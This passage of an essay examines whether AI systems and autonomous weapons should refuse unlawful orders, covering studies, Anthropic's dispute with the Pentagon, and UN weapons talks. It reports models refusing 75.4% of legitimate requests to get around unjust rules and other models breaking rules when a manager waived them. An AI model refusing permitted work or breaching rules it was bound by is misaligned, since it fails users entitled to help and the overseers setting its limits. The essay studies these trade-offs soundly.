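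In these tests, the closest parallel to an officer giving an unlawful order is a manager waiving a legal rule, and the models often complied. However, the stakes were trivial, and ten of the twelve were open models of the kind that companies adapt for office work. A model that breaks a purchasing rule might still refuse to bomb a village. In 96% of the violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so the record would usually show an investigator that the system had not overlooked the rule.

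Other models failed in the opposite direction. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to help write 1,290 short cases. In most of them, a user asks for help getting around a rule that is unjust or absurd, comes from an authority with no right to impose it, or should allow an exception. One user is a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on the cases, and another model classified the answers. The models refused 75.4% of requests where the rule did not deserve obedience. They engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but most often declined anyway.

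Only 47 of the cases involved military command, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how these models would treat a soldier. It does suggest that being inclined to refuse is different from being able to tell good rules from bad ones. A soldier who asked such a model how to avoid serving on a firing squad might get advice to follow his orders. Both studies used models that companies already offered to customers, and a stricter rule seems unlikely to fix either set of failures.

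### Wrongful refusal

A weapon that refuses lawful orders can also get people killed. A drone defending a village from a militia in civilian clothes might hold its fire because the attackers looked like villagers. Soldiers also wrongly refuse orders, but rarely all at once, whereas every copy of a system would make the same mistake.

A machine's wrongful refusals are likely to outnumber its justified ones because criminal orders are rare in most armies. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is criminal, and that a machine refuses 99% of criminal orders and 1% of lawful ones. In a million orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 9,999. After a few weeks, its operators would demand a way to switch the refusals off. If the machine wrongly refused only one lawful order in 100,000, it would wrongly refuse about ten in a million orders, and its operators would have reason to take a refusal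 seriously.

The numbers are invented, but they support giving the machine a short list of grounds for refusing. The law already limits a soldier's duty to disobey to manifestly unlawful orders, and a machine with the same limit would refuse to shoot guarded prisoners and leave a disputed air strike to a human. It would miss many unlawful attacks. Grimal and Pollard's machine, which would also refuse lawful orders given for bad reasons, would catch more of them but make many more mistakes. Language models show a similar trade-off. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 systems in which those that scored higher on safety also refused far more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89.

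### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful use"

The AI company Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave. Like the Forethought report on coups, the January 2026 version warns that advanced AI could replace the soldiers, officials and citizens whose cooperation was once needed to seize power. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

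The passage describes an aim and is not evidence that the models would meet it. Under the constitution, Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but should not sabotage the work or resist being retrained or shut down. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgment enough. A model that followed the constitution could refuse as Sibille did but could not write a letter like Ridenhour's, and its makers could train the refusal away. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models and states that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

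Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon over how its models could be used. It held a $200 million contract and, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

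The Pentagon's position resembles an army's usual attitude to its soldiers, who may refuse unlawful orders but not lawful ones they dislike. Officials also worried that people could die if a model stopped cooperating in the middle of an operation. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the government's evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that the company had objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use.

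Anthropic's stated reasons were that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that AI made mass surveillance far easier. In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans*, published on Dorf on Law, the law professor Michael Dorf argues that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that autonomous weapons in their present state would probably break international law. He reasons that a contract limited to lawful purposes therefore arguably excluded both already, without Anthropic's demand. Dorf, a sharp critic of the administration, concludes that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to interpret the law. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier has no better claim to interpret it. A private who doubts an order faces the same problem of whose interpretation counts, and under American military law a judge decides whether the order was lawful only afterwards.

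Two courts reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the statute behind it required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had enforced its restrictions in good faith. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a company that trains restrictions into a model "manipulates" it under the second statute, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson, who had seemed sympathetic to the government in Senator Kelly's case, dissented. She warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that the government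 disliked.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

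The case was about uses that the Pentagon called lawful, so the judges did not have to decide whether it may drop a supplier whose machines refuse only criminal orders. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon probably could. An American soldier who refuses an unlawful order commits no offence, but a company that builds the same refusal into a product has no such protection and may lose the customer. The Pentagon can also buy from another company, much as a commander can replace a rifleman who refuses.

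### Keeping a human who can refuse

The alternative is to require a person's consent for each attack. That person would have to see the target, have time to think and be free to say no. Requiring several people's consent would make it more likely that a criminal order is blocked. If each person independently had a 10% chance of refusing, five people would block the order 41% of the time, and it would take 22 to reach 90%. A single refusal would stop the attack, provided that the commander could not replace the refuser, whereas the rest of a firing squad can still shoot if one man refuses. The machine could also be built to refuse, so that either it or a person could block an attack.

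Armies have reasons to resist a rule requiring five signatures for each shot. Dorf notes that an autonomous weapon reacts faster than a remote operator can and keeps working when the enemy jams its communications. Collecting five signatures would take too long against incoming missiles. The rule would be less of a burden in an attack on people in a village, where a delay of a few minutes seldom matters much.

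States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Shany and Shereshevsky note that the treaty's expert group had failed to agree on "meaningful human control", the usual phrase for what critics want. In September 2026 the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The group's report also set out possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked the treaty's November review conference to give the group one year to negotiate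 a binding protocol.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st without that mandate. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. The parties instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a treaty remains possible, because the expert group may recommend whether the result should be binding.

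The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on machines that target people would protect villagers better than built-in refusal, because a commander who wanted to shoot them would still need soldiers, who might refuse. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. A majority is enough there, but under the weapons convention any one of the 128 parties can still block a binding text in 2028.
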